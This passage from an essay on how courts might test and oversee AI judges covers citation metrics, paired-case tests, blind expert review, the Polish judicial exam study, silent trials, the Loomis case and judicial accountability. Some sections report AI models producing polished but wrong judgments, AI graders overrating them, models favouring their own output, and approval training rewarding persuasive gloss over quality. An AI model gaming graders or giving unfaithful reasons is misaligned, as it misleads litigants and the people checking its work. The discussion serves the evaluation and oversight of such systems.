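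Choi and Gulati accept that their measures are imperfect, and mainly want a president who passes over the top-ranked judges to explain why. That is a sensible use for the figures, but they show very little about wisdom. A wise judge may settle a case on a narrow point that no other court ever needs to cite. *Talking Judges*, by Knight and Gulati, describes a conference where some judges complained that citation counts reward sweeping opinions over careful, fact-driven ones. When the academics asked whether they would then accept a high count as a sign of bad judging, the judges replied that the counts showed nothing at all.

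Citations also depend on more than an opinion's quality. Varsava (2024) found that opinions by women and Black judges had lower citation scores, but that the gap disappeared after controlling for whether the court had published the opinion.

Brudney (2005), in *Foreseeing Greatness?*, applied similar measures to Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, childhood friends who both became Supreme Court justices. As appeal judges, Burger ranked second of 14 colleagues for output and Blackmun sixth of 12, while their opinions looked about equal in quality. Yet Blackmun is generally regarded as the more distinguished justice. Burger also scored better on one measure of independence, which in hindsight looks like an early sign of his aloof and sometimes quarrelsome manner as Chief Justice. Brudney once clerked for Blackmun, and two judges are a tiny sample, but the example shows how the same score can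 reflect either a strength or a fault. The critics of Choi and Gulati may have offered no better way to measure judges, as *Judging the judges* says, but that doesn't make the existing measures valid.

Judges do watch how often higher courts reverse them. Judges told Knight and Gulati that this can distort decisions. A losing party can appeal a judge's decision to dismiss a claim but not a refusal to dismiss it, so a judge who hates being reversed has a reason to let weak claims continue.

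Reversals may also depend on who wrote the ruling. Sen (2015), in *Is Justice Really Blind?*, studied about 1,500 federal trial judges and found that appeal courts reversed Black judges up to 10 percentage points more often than similar white judges. The gap, about 2,800 extra reversals over 12 years, remained after Sen allowed for experience, education, professional ratings and appeal panel make-up. Sen could not establish the cause, which may include bias among the appeal judges. Several American states survey lawyers about judges instead, but Sen cites research showing that women and minority judges score lower in these surveys even after allowing for reversal rates.

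Nobody has verified the wisdom of most human judges, so it would be unfair to demand proof of it from an AI. There are still good reasons to test an AI harder than a human judge. An unwise human judge hears perhaps a few hundred cases a year, while one model could hear every case. People also have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong, and much less of how models do.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

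In paired-case tests, researchers have mostly changed facts that should make no difference, such as a defendant's likeability. A test of wisdom also needs pairs in which the changed fact should matter even though the rule doesn't mention it. For example, two owners could both miss a deadline by reporting a leak on day 15, one because they had spent two weeks in hospital and the other because they forgot.

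Comparing the two cases avoids some of the disagreement among examiners. They may disagree about whether the hospital patient should win, but hardly anyone thinks her excuse is weaker than the forgetful owner's. An AI that excused only the forgetful owner would be wrong on almost any view.

The test needs both pairs where the change is relevant and pairs where it is irrelevant. An AI that always enforces the deadline would pass every pair where the change is irrelevant, and one that reacts to everything would notice every relevant change. An AI that tossed a coin for each version would excuse the patient and not the forgetful owner a quarter of the time, so five such results in 20 pairs would be no better than chance.

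Researchers can then vary the strength of the excuse, or move the complaint from day 15 to day 20, 40 or 90, to see when the AI stops accepting the complaint. Katz and Zamir present their experiments as a way to evaluate models when no single answer is demonstrably correct. Comparing the AI's cut-off with those of judges and laypeople would show whether the AI is unusually strict, but not whether it is wrong.

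A model may pass only because a short story draws attention to the fact that matters. In a real file, the hospital stay might appear only in a doctor's letter on page 214, so examiners should put some of the changed facts deep inside long files. They also can't write a pair for a problem nobody has thought of, the kind that most needs wisdom. Once the pairs become public, a developer can train a model to be lenient with hospital patients without making it better at recognising other excuses.

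### Experts who don't know which opinion is the AI's

In a blind comparison like Volokh's, experts say whether they prefer a judge's opinion or an AI's on the same case. A pass would show that experts like the AI's rulings at least as much as the judge's. An AI could realistically pass, since Posner and Saran cite a study by Nyarko and colleagues in which law professors preferred a language model's answers to students' contract questions over other professors' answers. But ruling on a contract is harder than explaining one, and the stakes are higher because a party could lose £3,000 from a bad ruling.

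The experts may recognise the AI's style, so somebody should put both opinions into the same format first. The experts also need the case file to see what an opinion leaves out. They should judge the result and the reasons separately.

The experts who review the opinions can be tested too. The organisers could plant ten opinions with serious flaws, such as a misread deadline or a missing piece of evidence. An expert who catches only three of them isn't qualified to declare the other opinions sound. This mostly tests how carefully the experts read. To test their wisdom the same way, the organisers would first have to agree on which rulings are unwise. When the experts disagree about whether a ruling is wise, the organisers should publish how they split instead of only an average.

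A small preference takes a lot of reading to detect. Suppose experts really do prefer the AI's opinion 55% of the time. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of seeing a preference that isn't there, and asks for an 80% chance of noticing one that is. The number of comparisons needed is then

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

At an hour each, that is about 20 weeks of full-time work for one expert. Detecting a 60% preference would take only about 190 comparisons. The calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, so they should cover many different cases. A hundred experts reading the same eight cases would produce 800 comparisons, but these would mostly show how the experts judged those eight cases.

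A large preference for an AI's opinions can hide a serious problem. If its opinions were slightly better in 99 cases and disastrous in the hundredth, the AI would still win 99% of the comparisons.

### Whether persuasive opinions are wise

In a blind comparison, an opinion counts as good if it persuades experts. This is fairly reasonable for human judges, who usually need to know the file and the law to write an opinion that convinces a well-informed reader. It is less reasonable for language models, because developers train them partly on human approval. People compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. Good judgement can win approval, but so can a confident tone, a balanced-sounding paragraph or a graceful concession to the losing side.

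A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the approval that an opinion receives is the sum of its quality and its gloss, which vary independently and follow bell curves. For an opinion that scores *A* points above average for approval,

expected quality above average = *A* × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of gloss)

If quality and gloss vary equally, an opinion that scores 10 points above average in approval is, on average, 5 points above average in quality. If gloss has three times the spread, its variance is nine times as large, and an opinion with the same approval score is on average only 1 point above average in quality. In that case, the system Volokh suggests, which writes several opinions and issues the most persuasive one, would be choosing mostly for gloss.

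Clear writing often comes from clear thinking, but training could weaken that link. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), describes a leading OpenAI model as very intelligent but very low in wisdom, and as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's opinion, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from a model that had learned to please graders faster than it learned to judge well.

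An opinion's persuasiveness is better evidence that it is right when the reader has time and can check it against the file. It is weakest as evidence on questions such as how much weight to give a hospital stay against a deadline, because the file doesn't contain the answer.

### The Polish exam

The most familiar way to test a candidate is an examination. Karp and colleagues gave three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model) the written papers from Poland's 2025 examination after the human candidates had finished. The researchers had not seen the questions beforehand, kept to the time limits and submitted the models' first answers uncorrected. The models could search a database of statutes and rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

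On the 50 knowledge questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because a limit on how fast the researchers could query it allowed only 30 answers, 20 of them correct. The examining committee had expected more than 90%.

The models did much worse at writing a judgment. To pass, a candidate needed 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. None of the three models scored above 37, and the committee said that errors would have disqualified them all anyway. GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case". Claude reached a largely correct result but supported it with contradictory reasoning and provisions that didn't exist.

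Karp and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-4o, to mark the same judgments. They gave it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Candidate | Total from the committee | Total from GPT-4o | Committee's mark for use of the law | GPT-4o's mark for use of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

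GPT-4o gave each model 28 of the 30 points for using the law, while the committee gave each of them zero. Committee members admitted that the polished judgments had looked correct to them too at first, and one comment on GPT-4.1's was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

Other evidence on AI graders is more favourable. Posner and Saran cite a study by Cope and colleagues in which models' marks for American law exams correlated with the professors' marks at up to 0.93. But correlation measures whether two graders' marks rise and fall together, not whether one grader is far more generous. The two sets of total marks in the Polish study have a correlation of about 0.80, even though GPT-4o would have passed three candidates who all failed. Three judgments are too few for that figure to mean much, but the example shows why a court choosing an AI grader should ask how often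 it passes work that experts fail.

The human marking was not perfect either. The committee presumably knew it was marking AI work. According to the paper, the committee also criticised Claude for naming one judge when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed one. These criticisms concern the same case, so they can't both be right, and either the committee or the paper made a mistake.

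All four models are now obsolete, and a current one would probably use the statutes much better. But passing the exam would show less about an AI than about a person. The exam was designed for experienced lawyers, who have normally learned a lot about people and disputes that it doesn't cover. An AI could pass without having learned any of this, particularly if its developer had trained it on past papers.

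### AI graders and opposing AIs

Newer AI graders can also favour their own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the results of testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a court used a model to compare AI rulings with human ones, the model might likewise favour the AI rulings. In the Polish study, GPT-4o ranked Anthropic's model above the one from its own maker, OpenAI, but it had no human judgment to compare them with.

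AI graders are more useful for checks with definite answers, such as whether a cited case exists or a quotation is accurate. In another part of the Polish study, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 real cases with about 98% accuracy. The court could use a model for such checks and have its experts grade the rest.

Another approach, which AI safety researchers call debate, uses AIs to help a human examiner find mistakes. One AI attacks a ruling, another defends it, and the human decides which is right. This relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. If the attacking AI points out that the ruling ignores a photograph on page 214 of the file, the examiner can look at that page.

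A ruling that passes a debate between two AIs has survived a determined critic, but the examiner may just have preferred the better debater. Both AIs may also miss the same problem, and an attacker can find something to criticise in any ruling. Suppose an examiner reviews 50 flawed rulings and 50 sound ones. Working alone, the examiner rejects 20 of the flawed rulings and 5 of the sound ones. After hearing a debate on each ruling, the examiner rejects 40 flawed rulings and 25 sound ones. The debates help the examiner catch 20 more flawed rulings, but also lead the examiner to reject 20 more sound ones.

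Debate helps least where people disagree about values. An examiner could hear the best arguments for and against excusing the hospital patient and still choose unwisely.

### Dissents that later won

In some old cases, we now seem to know which judges were wise. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed Louisiana to segregate railway carriages by race. Only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, and in 1954 the Court rejected segregation in public schools. Examiners could give an AI the law and facts of 1896 and see whether it agreed with Harlan. If it did, that would suggest it could recognise an injustice that most judges of the time accepted.

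Every current language model has been trained on text about *Plessy*, and changing the names would not disguise the case. A developer could train a model only on texts written before 1896, but that model would have far less to learn from and would not be the one the court wanted to use. Even a model that had never encountered *Plessy* might pass because it had learned modern views about race, which would not show that it could see past the prejudices of its own time.

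The choice of cases is also a problem. If examiners use only dissents that later won, an AI that always sided with the dissenter would get every case right. They should also include dissents that were wrong and never prevailed. Harlan was right in the best-known test case, but in 1898 he joined a dissent that would have denied citizenship to a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, and he would fail a test based on that case.

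An AI may have memorized the outcomes of past appeals, so examiners could test it on appeals decided after its training ended. This would show whether the AI agrees with the higher court, which may be wrong. The best test would record the AI's views on today's disputes and assess them in fifty years, but courts can't wait that long to decide whether to use it.

### Silent trials

A silent trial is probably the best test of an AI judge's everyday competence. The AI decides the same real cases as a working court, and nobody reads its rulings until the judge has ruled. The AI can't have read about the outcome, the case files are as untidy as usual, and no party suffers if the AI is wrong.

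Suppose the AI and the judges disagree in 120 of 1,000 cases. To assess who was right, a panel reviews those 120 without knowing which rulings are the AI's. If it prefers the AI's ruling in 66 of them, that is 55%, but choosing by coin flip would favor the AI at least that often about one time in six. The panel should also review some of the 880 cases in which the AI and the judges agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

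Clean results can be less reassuring than they look. Suppose a panel reviews 300 of the AI's rulings and finds no grave error, such as evicting a tenant who owed nothing. If the AI made grave errors in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If reviewers find no grave errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 10,000 grave errors in a million cases. When no grave errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed, so the court would need 30,000 clean cases to lower the limit to 100 errors in a million. A single grave error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the reviewers notice only half of all grave errors, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even when they find none in the 300 cases.

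No court has checked its human judges this thoroughly, so the panel should also review their rulings in the same 300 cases. It can then compare the AI with human judges rather than with a perfect standard.

Few ordinary cases test wisdom, which is also a problem for the examiners. If one case in 200 has a hidden injustice, as Elmer Palmer's did, 300 cases will probably contain only one or two. An AI could get those wrong and still look excellent overall. The examiners need to add difficult cases and make them look like the others.

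A silent trial also can't show how people would behave if the AI's rulings counted. For instance, lawyers would rehearse their arguments on the same model. And the trial doesn't test the parts of a judge's job that happen outside the case file, such as calming two angry neighbours and getting them to settle.

### Appeals from a working AI judge

Once an AI decides real disputes, the court can count appeals and reversals. Suppose it makes 10,000 rulings, the losing parties appeal 300, and a human judge reverses 30. That is 10% of appeals but only 0.3% of rulings. The second figure may be low because the AI is usually right, or because few people will pay to appeal a £3,000 dispute over a bathroom.

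Sen's results suggest that appeal judges may react to a ruling's author as well as to the ruling itself. Some might distrust anything an AI wrote, while others might assume that software doesn't make mistakes. Training the AI to avoid reversals could also teach it to prefer orders that nobody can appeal, as a human judge who dislikes being reversed might. The court can reduce these problems by mixing a random sample of unappealed rulings in with the appeals, without telling the reviewing judges which rulings were appealed or whether a human or an AI wrote them.

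### What happened after the ruling

Bail is one of the few areas where later events partly test a ruling. Court records show whether released defendants failed to appear, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. A judge who detained everyone would therefore have no recorded errors.

In a 2018 study comparing a statistical model with judges in New York, Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences in judges' leniency. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss it. The researchers ask the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 8 of those 10 missed their court date, the remaining 80 include only 10 who did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. The researchers don't have to guess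 what any of the remaining 80 would have done if released, because the lenient judge released them all.

However, this method works only for detaining more people than the lenient judge did. Any estimate of the benefits of releasing people whom every judge would have detained depends on assumptions about how they would have behaved. This includes part of the study's estimated reduction in jailing. Those assumptions could be wrong if, for example, the model rates a defendant as low-risk based on his file, but the judge heard him threaten to leave the country.

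The outcome may also be a poor measure of wisdom. Where the law lets a judge consider family circumstances, it may be right to release a mother with a 20% risk of absconding so that her children don't go into care. If she absconds, the decision will count as a failure, though it may have been a reasonable risk.

Other courts could also follow up their rulings. A housing court could randomly assign consenting landlords and tenants to an AI or a human judge, then check a year later how many tenants had kept to their payment plans. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but somebody would still have to choose which outcomes to measure. An AI rewarded for repaid rent would learn to give extra time only to tenants who were almost certain to pay, so a tenant who had just lost a job would be unlikely to get it.

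### A staged programme

The tests have different weaknesses, so a court should combine them, starting with those that are cheap and can't hurt anyone. It should also choose one type of dispute and write down the pass marks before it sees any results.

| Stage | What the court does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the system | Freezes the model version, the instructions and the legal database | The supplier can change the model without notice |
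| Paired cases | Runs thousands of pairs, with some of the changed facts deep in long files | Rulings often move in the wrong direction |
| Blind marking | Mixes AI and human judgments on new cases, and uses examiners who have caught planted flaws | Experts clearly prefer the human judgments, or find a grave error |
| Silent trial | Compares sealed AI rulings with those of the judges in 3,000 real cases, with difficult cases added | The AI makes more grave errors than the judges |
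| Limited use | Lets the AI make provisional rulings, with free appeals to a human, random checks and a follow-up after a year | Checks of unappealed rulings find errors that the silent trial missed |

Reviewing 3,000 rulings from the silent trial at an hour each would take ten people about eight weeks. Even if they found no grave errors, there could still be up to 1,000 in a million cases. That rate might be acceptable for parking fines if people could easily appeal, but not for evictions.

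The AI should also be able to pass a case to a human at any stage. Suppose the examiners hide 20 difficult cases among 1,000, and the AI refers 100 cases, including 18 of the 20. It has recognised most of the cases that it shouldn't decide, but it has also made 82 unnecessary referrals. Recognising such cases may be the most useful part of wisdom to test, because examiners can often agree that a case is hard even when they disagree about how to decide it.

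Test results apply only to the system that the court tested, so the court has to repeat part of the testing programme after a model update, a rewritten prompt or a new legal database. A newer model can be worse at a particular task. GPT-4.1, for example, did worse than the older GPT-4o in the choice-of-law experiment.

To test a new version, the court can reuse its files, its trained examiners and their earlier verdicts. It can run the new version on the 3,000 old cases overnight. If the new version orders something different in 90 of them, the examiners can start with those 90 and then check a sample of the rest, in case the reasons it gives have become worse. But old cases are no longer a reliable test if the developer has used them to improve the model, so the court also needs a secret reserve of cases and another silent trial on new ones. That trial may take months, and AI companies often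 replace their models within months, so a court that insisted on using the newest model might never finish testing one.

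## Transparency and accountability

Even a well-tested AI judge will decide some cases wrongly. If it orders the owner of the bathroom to pay £2,300 because it misread the date of an email, the owner needs a way to discover the mistake, and somebody has to be accountable for it.

### Four kinds of transparency

A court can publish the reasons for a ruling, disclose that an AI took part, let outsiders inspect the system, or explain how the system works internally. People tend to call all of these transparency, but each helps the owner with a different complaint.

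If an AI judge publishes its reasons, the losing party can use them to appeal. For example, if the ruling states that the party first complained in May, they can produce an email showing that they complained in March. But models often leave out factors that influenced their decisions, and published reasons are much less useful for challenging those.

Disclosure lets the owner ask whether the judge read the file and whether the law allows a court to use AI this way. But a notice that says only "AI was used" is nearly useless. Ordinary research and citation-checking software now contains AI, so an honest court would have to put the notice on almost every judgment. The owner needs to know what the AI did, for example whether it wrote the findings before the judge opened the file.

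With access to the system, the owner could have an expert correct the date, run the file again and see whether the £2,300 changes. The expert would need a record of the exact model, instructions and documents that the court used, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The expert could also rerun the original file several times. If the system found for the builder in only 11 of 20 runs, the owner could fairly complain that the order had depended on luck.

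Understanding the system's inner workings would let the owner show what caused the ruling, but nobody can yet explain a large language model's output that way. Anyone can download an open-weight model and look at its billions of numbers, but that won't show them why it accepted the builder's account. Courts have never offered this kind of explanation for human judges either, so the owner probably loses more by being unable to test the system than by not having the explanation.

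### A secret score in Wisconsin

The best-known case on secret software in court is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016 (opinions reproduced by FindLaw). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant's record and interview answers with those of other offenders. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, although the report carried a warning that they were not meant to decide whether anyone went to prison.

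Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program produced it. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, could check the 21 answers it listed about his record, and could argue that the score was wrong.

This answer deals with only half of Loomis's complaint. He could have corrected the report's count of 12 previous arrests if it was wrong, but he had no way to show that the formula gave arrests far too much weight, if it did.

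The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared men only with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, without establishing which account was right. An expert could probably have settled the question, without Northpointe having to reveal its formula, by entering Loomis's answers again with the gender changed to female. The score should fall if the program counted being male against him, and rise if it compared women only with other women, whose records are lighter on average.

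The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine the sentence. Reports must now carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the program describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk from minority offenders. A judge learns from these warnings that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

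Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who gives a longer sentence because of the score has relied on it at least a little, and there is no point in considering a score that can't change the decision. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but nobody can check, because he can't decide the case again as if he had never seen it.

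Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She called the court's refusal of a brief from Northpointe a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get". Loomis lacked access to the program, and the judges who ruled on his complaint did not understand it much better than he did.

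### An AI clerk in California

Loomis at least knew about the score, but parties in Los Angeles and Riverside counties may not know that an AI has worked on their case. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), both counties' courts began trials this year of a tool from the company Learned Hand, which combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Riverside pays $10,000, and seven of its staff attorneys use the tool, mainly to draft research memos. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000, and six judges and their research attorneys there use the tool for research, summaries and help drafting tentative rulings.

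Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether litigants know about the tests. Their policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document. A judge who accepted a ten-page AI draft and rewrote one paragraph would not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided. If so, the trial is sensible, because a mistake cannot harm any party. However, the contract also allows tests on live cases. Outsiders have to rely on the court's statements, because the court would not describe in detail how it will decide whether to extend the tool to criminal and family cases, and Learned Hand has not published the results of its own accuracy and bias tests.

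The contract covers two types of criminal motion, including requests from convicted people for another hearing. Two judges told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might also help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court's executive officer and the company's founder denied any such plan. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun. One judge who heard the presentation feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

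In a letter, Riff (2026), a supervising judge of the Los Angeles Superior Court, promises that human judicial officers will always make the decisions. This promise does not help a litigant who wants to know what the judge read before deciding.

Courts ask for more openness from other people than from judges. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their evidence. But English guidance for judges has not generally obliged them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The difference is partly justified, because a witness statement should be in the witness's own words and judges have always had help. Still, the owner may care as much about who wrote the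 ruling as about who wrote the builder's statement.

### Who answers for a wrong ruling

Once an error is found in an AI ruling, such as a misread date, accountability can mean that somebody has to explain the ruling, can reverse it, loses a job over it, or pays compensation. The one held accountable might be the judge who approved the ruling, the court that bought the system, the company that supplied it, or the model itself.

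| | Explaining | Being reversed | Discipline or removal | Paying damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gives reasons under their own name | A higher court can overturn the ruling | Possible for misconduct, rarely for a mistake | Almost never, because of immunity |
| Court | Can publish its tests and instructions | Can suspend the system and reopen cases | Managers can lose their posts | Rarely, because states limit claims over judicial decisions |
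| Supplier | Explains what its contract or the law requires | Can correct the software, but not the ruling | The court can cancel the contract | Mainly to the court, if the contract allows it |
| Model | Writes an explanation that may be unfaithful | A court can overturn its ruling, but the model learns nothing unless somebody retrains it | The court can switch it off | Owns nothing |

The table is fairly full when a judge is involved, but much of the accountability it lists is already weak. The US Congress has removed only eight federal judges in its history, none of them for getting the law wrong. For an ordinary mistake, the owner's main remedy is an appeal, which might recover the £2,300 but would take months.

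If the AI's ruling takes effect without a judge, the first row no longer applies. The owner asks the court why it accepted the wrong date, and the court replies that it did not write the software. The supplier replies that the court chose to use the software for this purpose, and that its contract is with the court. A human can still reverse the ruling if the owner appeals, but nobody faces discipline or pays compensation. The law could fill part of this gap by making suppliers liable to the parties. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will not help the owner because they compensate for injury and property damage but not for purely financial loss.

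Switching the model off protects future litigants. Discipline is also meant to make the next decision-maker more careful, and switching the model off does that only if the supplier loses enough money to care.

When a judge stays involved, the opposite danger is that the judge will be blamed for the system's mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents with automated aircraft and cars, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A judge who has six minutes to approve each draft would be formally accountable for mistakes that nobody could have caught in that time.

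### Two withdrawn orders

Two American cases from 2025 show how accountability worked when a human judge was clearly responsible. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case that contained quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order blocking a state law. According to the same article, the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case.

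In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his policy. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". In letters dated a day apart, both judges said in almost the same words that somebody had posted an early draft that skipped their usual several rounds of review.

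Lawyers for the parties caught both mistakes after the internal checks had missed them, in Neals's case 22 days after the opinion appeared. Both judges then quickly withdrew the faulty text but were slower to explain it. Wingate described the errors as "clerical" in August, and neither judge gave a full account until October, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them.

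Both judges also removed the faulty version from public view so that nobody would cite it. That worry is reasonable, but a clear label across the top would have addressed it and let others study what went wrong. Wingate's order survives in the public record only because it is attached to a later motion. Each letter reports that the judge dealt with the junior person's conduct and tightened procedures, but neither mentions any penalty for the judge. Neals's policy was oral and is now written, while Wingate's chambers have a second clerk review each draft and attach a printout of every case it cites.

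These mistakes were comparatively easy to find because anyone can look up a quotation. In Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?*, Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana said that when judges sign an order with something wrong in it, "that's the law".

### Immunity in *Phillips v. Parlade*

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in his Nevada divorce, tried to hold Judge Mari Parlade accountable for how she handled five of his motions. She denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "Memorandum of Points and Authorities". Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts Phillips's reply that the heading was there but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that an AI had read the motions and that the judge had not checked its work.

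The mistake doesn't prove that Parlade used AI. A hurried clerk could make the same one, and a language model would normally recognise a heading however it was capitalised. Berman, in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*, notes that nothing in the decision supports the claim.

Judges in the United States are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Losing parties are expected to appeal instead of suing the judge, because the fear of being sued might influence a judge's decisions. The immunity does not cover acts that are not judicial or acts taken in the complete absence of jurisdiction.

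Phillips tried to use both, arguing that if an AI had made the whole decision, the judge had not performed a judicial act and had no jurisdiction to hand the decision over. On 12 August 2026, the federal court in Nevada dismissed the case permanently. It reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned a case before this judge, and that nobody had alleged that anything happened outside her chambers. Phillips had also cited no authority for his jurisdiction argument.

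The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, because she was immune either way. It also did not decide whether a ruling made wholly by AI would be valid. That question would arise on appeal, where a court could overturn the ruling and still leave the judge immune. The Quebec court that annulled Jeanniot's award ruled on validity, so the two decisions do not conflict. The Nevada decision also leaves open whether a judge who delegated everything could face discipline, and whether an AI supplier could share the immunity. The court's reasoning rests on a judge doing a judge's job, so it would not obviously apply to a ruling that no judge issued. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

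The result is easy to defend on the facts, because a party who dislikes a ruling should not be able to sue the judge by guessing that software wrote it. But it means that the threat of damages will not make judges in the United States check AI drafts, so the pressure to check has to come from appeals, disciplinary bodies and the judge's own conscience.

### How well people check a machine's work

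Courts and suppliers usually respond to these worries by promising that a human will review everything. Researchers have studied such reviewers for decades, mostly in fields other than law.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

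Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a task closer to reading a case file. They had to solve a business problem using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The numbers suggested one answer, but a careful reading of the interviews showed that it was wrong, so the notes played much the same role as the owner's photograph of the puddle. About 84% of consultants who worked alone got the problem right, compared with 60–70% of those who could use GPT-4. The group given a short briefing on how to use GPT-4 did worst. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might read the interviews properly, but the human behaviour is less likely to have changed.

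A draft can also influence a judge who knows not to trust it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 gave nearly eight. If a number everybody knows is meaningless can shift a sentence, a reasoned draft proposing £2,300 will probably pull the reviewer towards that figure.

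Judges do not always follow software, however. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that showing a judge a risk assessment made little overall difference to pretrial release decisions. A finished draft ruling is more tempting to accept than a risk score because it already supplies the decision and the reasons for it. There is still very little direct evidence on how judges treat AI-written rulings. The closest comes from the Polish examiners, who admitted that the models' failed judgments had at first looked correct to them.

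### Minutes of review per case

Whether a judge's approval of an AI's draft means anything depends largely on how much time the judge has to check it. Suppose the bathroom file has 80 pages of about 300 words, and a judge reads 240 words a minute. Reading the file takes 100 minutes, reading a 1,440-word draft takes 6, and looking up the four cases the draft cites takes another 16. Without the AI, the judge would spend an hour writing the ruling. A judge has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for this work, and the court receives 10,000 such cases.

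| What the judge does | Minutes per case | Judges needed | Mistakes the judge could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft | 6 | 0.7 | Contradictions and bad arithmetic |
| Also looks up its authorities | 22 | 2.4 | Invented or misquoted cases |
| Also reads the file | 122 | 13.6 | The wrong date and the missing photograph |
| Decides without AI | 176 | 19.6 | – |

For this file, a judge's approval is a real check only if the judge spends about two hours on it. The AI still saves the court roughly 30% of its judges' time, which is useful, but a government that expects to save 97% is assuming that judges will read only the drafts and not the file.

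Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas reports a bigger gain. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes how he wrote a 130-page decision in the ordinary way, then had an AI draft findings from the same public documents. He estimates that a checked AI draft could have cut the work from ten months to two. The saving could well be larger for long decisions because they take proportionally more writing. But Rodriguez already knew the case when he read the AI's draft, and a judge new to the case would find the errors more slowly.

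Better drafts could reduce the two hours. If each finding had a page number, the judge could check the email's date in seconds. Page numbers wouldn't reveal the photograph that the draft leaves out, so somebody still has to read the rest of the file, at least in a random sample of cases. The judge could also write down a provisional result before opening the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar steps, such as making people decide before they saw an AI's advice. These steps made people rely less on bad advice, but people liked those versions of the system least.

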